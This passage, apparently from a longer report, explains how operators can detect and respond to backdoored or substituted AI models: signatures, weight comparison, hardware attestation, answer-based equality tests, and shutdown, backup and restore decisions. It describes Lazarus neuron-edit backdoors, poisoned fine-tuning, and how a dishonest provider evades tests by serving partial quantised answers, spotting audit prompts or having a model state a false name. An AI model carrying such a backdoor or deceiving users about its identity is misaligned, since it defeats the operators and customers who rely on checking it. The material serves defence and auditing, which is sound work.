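A digital signature solves this problem because an attacker without the maker's secret key can't sign the replacement. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. The signing program hashes every file and then signs the list of hashes. The list can cover configuration files as well as weights, which matters because an attacker can change what a model does by editing only its prompt template.

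Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes signing each model automatically during training. The training program gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and the signature goes into a log. An employee who secretly signed a doctored model in the company's name would leave an entry in the log, but someone at the company would still have to read the log and notice it.

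A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but Zeng and colleagues stress that it does not show the model is safe. Mithril Security could have validly signed its altered model under the misspelled name "EleuterAI", so users also have to check that the name is the right one. Compressing a model changes its hash, so the original signature no longer covers it and the person who compressed it has to sign the new version.

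### Comparing a checkpoint with its base

Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model, the one its publisher claims to have started from, before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts most weights a little at each step, so the changes are spread widely. An edit like Lazarus has to make a few dormant neurons strong enough to override the model's normal choice of token, which takes large changes in a few places. For each neuron, an auditor can calculate

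change = ‖w′ − w‖ / ‖w‖

where w is the neuron's weights in the base model and w′ is its weights in the checkpoint. Suppose fine-tuning changes each of the 12,000 neurons in a layer by about 1%, and an attacker changes seven of them by 200%. The average change is still only about 1.1%, but the seven neurons are at the top of a sorted list.

This comparison would probably miss the backdoors that Syros and colleagues planted by fine-tuning on poisoned sessions, because that training also makes small changes to many weights. It can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, since both files contain it. It can also raise false alarms, because some honest developers train only part of a model.

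An auditor without the base model has to search the checkpoint alone for odd weights. Zeng and colleagues report some of the error rates that Kirkwood found missing from Microsoft's article. They tested two AI models as auditors on 114 checkpoints with Lazarus edits and 103 clean ones. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the edited checkpoints and 1% of the clean ones, but never declared any checkpoint clean. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a verdict more often. It flagged 56% of the edited checkpoints and 2% of the clean ones, and wrongly declared 41% of the edited ones clean.

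A simpler program, which combined five measurements of the neurons in the last layer, did better at finding the edits. On a separate test set, it caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones. All the edited checkpoints were Lazarus variants of three models, so the program might do much worse on another kind of edit.

### Attestation by secure hardware

A company that runs its own servers can check a model file's hash each time it loads the file, but this misses bits that flip in memory afterwards. A customer who rents a model over the internet has no file to check. Signatures on stored files don't cover the model's answers. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (not a standard), Sharif states that no production system signs each answer to tie it to a particular model version.

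*Attestation* is the closest substitute. Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, an area isolated from the rest of the machine. When the model loads there, the hardware records hashes of the software and the weights and signs them with a key built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.

Running a model inside the secure area slows it only slightly when it handles many requests at once. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, it produced 943 tokens a second inside the secure area and 971 outside it, a drop of about 3%. The drop was 15% with a single request, but commercial services rarely handle one request at a time.

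The provider has to offer attestation, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Someone also has to be able to inspect the serving software, or its hash means little. If a company keeps its weights secret, the customer can confirm that today's model is the same as yesterday's but can't examine the model itself. A backdoored model also passes attestation if its hash is the expected one.

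### Testing a service by its answers

Without attestation, a customer can check which model is running only by sending prompts and comparing the answers with those of a trusted copy. A provider may have swapped the model to save money, for example by serving a *quantised* version, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Even if the swap was not malicious, the customer's safety checks on the original model no longer apply.

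In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) presented an early test of whether a service runs the same model as a reference copy. They collected answers from both and counted how often two answers had the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source matched noticeably more often than answers from different sources, the models probably differed. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected a quantised or watermarked model 77% of the time. In summer 2024, they tried it on 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

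Cai and colleagues then showed how a provider could get around such tests. When only a fifth of the answers came from a quantised model, the test of Gao and colleagues performed at chance. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style were right about 50% of the time on quantised models, no better than guessing. Asking the model its name didn't help either, because a provider can instruct it to give a false one. The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens are more revealing, but they vary somewhat between machines, and many providers withhold them.

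In October 2026, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, published a cheaper test. It uses five prompts that ask the model to pick from a short list, such as a number or a colour. Models have different favourites. The customer sends each prompt 50 times and compares the choices with 1,000 stored answers from the official service, using the standard formula

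χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Here "expected" is the count each source would produce if both picked each answer at the same rate. Suppose the official model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers and the suspect service picks it in 15 of 50. Together they picked 7 in 58.6% of answers, so the suspect service should have picked it about 29 times. χ² is 17.7, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000 if the models were the same.

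That chance is the prompt's p-value, and the test combines the five values into one:

T = average of tan(π(½ − p))

combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

If one prompt has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four each have 0.5, the combined value is about 0.005. One revealing prompt is therefore enough to tell the two models apart, even if they have the same favourites on all the others.

Across 16 current models, the test clearly separated honest services from substitutes, even when the two models came from the same family. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents on the four models that Miao and colleagues priced, and the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for each. But only one in 16 of the cases averaged was an honest service, so that accuracy is compatible with false alarms in up to 8% of honest audits. The test aims for a false alarm rate of 5%, which would give a customer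 who audited an honest service every day about 18 false alarms a year.

Small changes in settings can also make a model fail the test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message). A DeepSeek model failed at least 99% of the time after moderate changes, such as a request for lowercase answers. A failed test shows that something differs from the official service, but the difference might be only a hidden instruction.

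A passed test doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Lazarus barely changes a model's ordinary predictions, so an edited model would probably pass. A dishonest provider could also recognise the five prompts and send only those to the right model.

### When stopping costs less than continuing

An operator who suspects a compromise has to choose between integrity and availability. Taking the model offline protects integrity, but users lose the service just as they would if an attacker had flooded it.

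Suppose a compromised model would cost a company $1 million an hour and downtime costs $50,000 an hour. If p is the probability that the model is compromised, stopping pays when

p × $1,000,000 > $50,000

which means when p is above 5%. The company doesn't need to think a compromise likely, and at 6% it should stop even though the model is probably clean.

The calculation assumes that stopping the model prevents the whole loss. If the attacker has already copied the company's passwords, stopping it may prevent only half the loss, and the threshold rises to 10%. The costs are also guesses, and in a hospital or an emergency call centre, an hour of downtime might do more harm than an hour of slightly worse answers.

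The hardest number to estimate is p. Suppose the program that Zeng and colleagues tested flags the company's model. It caught 91.4% of edited checkpoints, and it wrongly flagged three clean ones out of 31, or 9.7%. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The probability of compromise after the alarm also depends on how likely it was beforehand:

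| Probability before the alarm | If the false positive rate is 2% | If it is 9.7% | If it is 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 51% | 28% |

The company should keep the model running in the top row and stop it in the bottom row. The right decision in the middle row depends on a false positive rate that nobody has measured well. Nobody really knows which row applies. A model with a valid signature from a well-known developer probably belongs nearer the top than an anonymous compressed copy, but there are too few known cases to quantify this. The table also assumes that any attacker used a Lazarus edit.

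If a server refuses to load any checkpoint whose signature doesn't verify, an attacker can keep the service offline after its next restart by changing one byte of the stored file. As with a safety filter, the operator has to choose between failing open and failing closed. Failing closed is usually right here, because a second signed copy kept elsewhere can end the outage quickly.

### Limiting an agent's permissions while doubt remains

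The company can keep the model running but take away the permissions that make a compromise so damaging. Microsoft's advice, reported by Help Net Security, includes running the agent's code in a *sandbox* (an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer), restricting its outgoing network traffic, and having a person approve important actions. Zeng and colleagues add that companies should log commands, file changes and network calls, which would also give investigators records to examine.

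Suppose these limits cost the company $10,000 an hour in slower work and reduce the cost of a compromise from $1 million to $100,000 an hour. The expected cost per hour of each option is then

normal operation: p × $1,000,000

limited permissions: $10,000 + p × $100,000

shutdown: $50,000

Limiting permissions is the cheapest option whenever p is between about 1% and 40%. All three values in the middle row of the table fall in that range, so the company can choose this option without knowing the false positive rate.

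These limits work only against harmful actions. A sandbox can't prevent a model from doing harm through its answers, such as by giving slanted medical advice.

### Backup models

A backup can keep a service available while engineers examine the main model, but companies may check it less carefully because they rarely use it. Suppose a shutdown costs the company $50,000 an hour, the backup's weaker answers cost $10,000 an hour, and a compromised backup would cost another $1 million an hour. If there is a 2% chance that the backup is compromised, its expected cost is $30,000 an hour, which is less than the cost of a shutdown. At a 5% chance, it would be $60,000, and the company would do better to close the service. With these figures, the backup is worth using only if its chance of compromise is below 4%.

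The chance that the backup is compromised may rise along with suspicion of the main model. If both came from the same base model or sat in the same storage system, evidence that the main model is compromised also suggests that the backup is. A backup from another developer avoids most of this risk. An attacker who had compromised only the backup could also flood the main service with requests to push everyone onto the backup.

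If there is no official backup, users may find their own, and the market for resold access gives some idea of what they might get. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often to people in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 models sold by three of the services, and 11 failed a check of whether the answers came from the advertised model. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

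Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed check supports the suspicion that a reseller swapped the model, but can't establish with certainty which model answered or whether anyone intended to deceive. For a hospital that switched to such a service during an outage, the drop in accuracy would matter more than the reason for it.

Some providers openly send requests to a backup model when they are busy. A customer can estimate how often this happens using the test by Miao and colleagues. Suppose the main model picks the number 7 in 60% of its answers, the backup in 20%, and the service in 30%. The backup gave about (60 − 30) / (60 − 20), or 75%, of the service's answers. In simulations where each model answered half the requests, estimates were typically off by about six percentage points with 250 requests and about three with 1,000. These simulations assumed that the provider chose which requests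 to send to the backup at random.

### Restoring a clean checkpoint

To recover, the company replaces the suspect model with a checkpoint it has good reason to trust. Engineers should first save a copy of the suspect model, including the weights in memory. They also have to find out how the attacker got in. If a stolen password still gives access to the storage system, the attacker can alter the restored file too.

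It can be hard to decide which checkpoint is clean. Suppose a company saves one every Monday and finds that an intruder had access to its storage from Wednesday 14 October. The checkpoint from 12 October should be safe if its hash matches a record the intruder couldn't change. If the company can tell from its logs only that the break-in happened some time in September or October, it has to go back to a checkpoint from August and lose every improvement since then, possibly including security fixes.

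An old checkpoint doesn't help if the poison was in the pre-training data, because every version trained on that data may have the backdoor. The company would then need to switch to a different base model or retrain without the poisoned documents, which could take months. Replacing the model doesn't remove false documents from a search index or false notes from an agent's memory, so engineers have to restore the index and the memory separately.

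The company should return the restored model to service with limited permissions and add more as it passes checks. It can practise the whole procedure in advance. If a practice run shows that recovery takes six hours, and downtime costs $50,000 an hour, a shutdown will cost at least $300,000, so a well-checked backup may be cheap by comparison.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers both properties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article mentions technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this, but it does not require every system to have a backup.

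Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks, including poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. A company that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded checkpoint would have good reason to check the checkpoint's signature and compare it with the base model. The article sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate.

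These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't rank availability against integrity, so it gives an operator little help in deciding when to shut down a suspect model. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it safely, but it doesn't specify how likely a compromise must be before they should do so.
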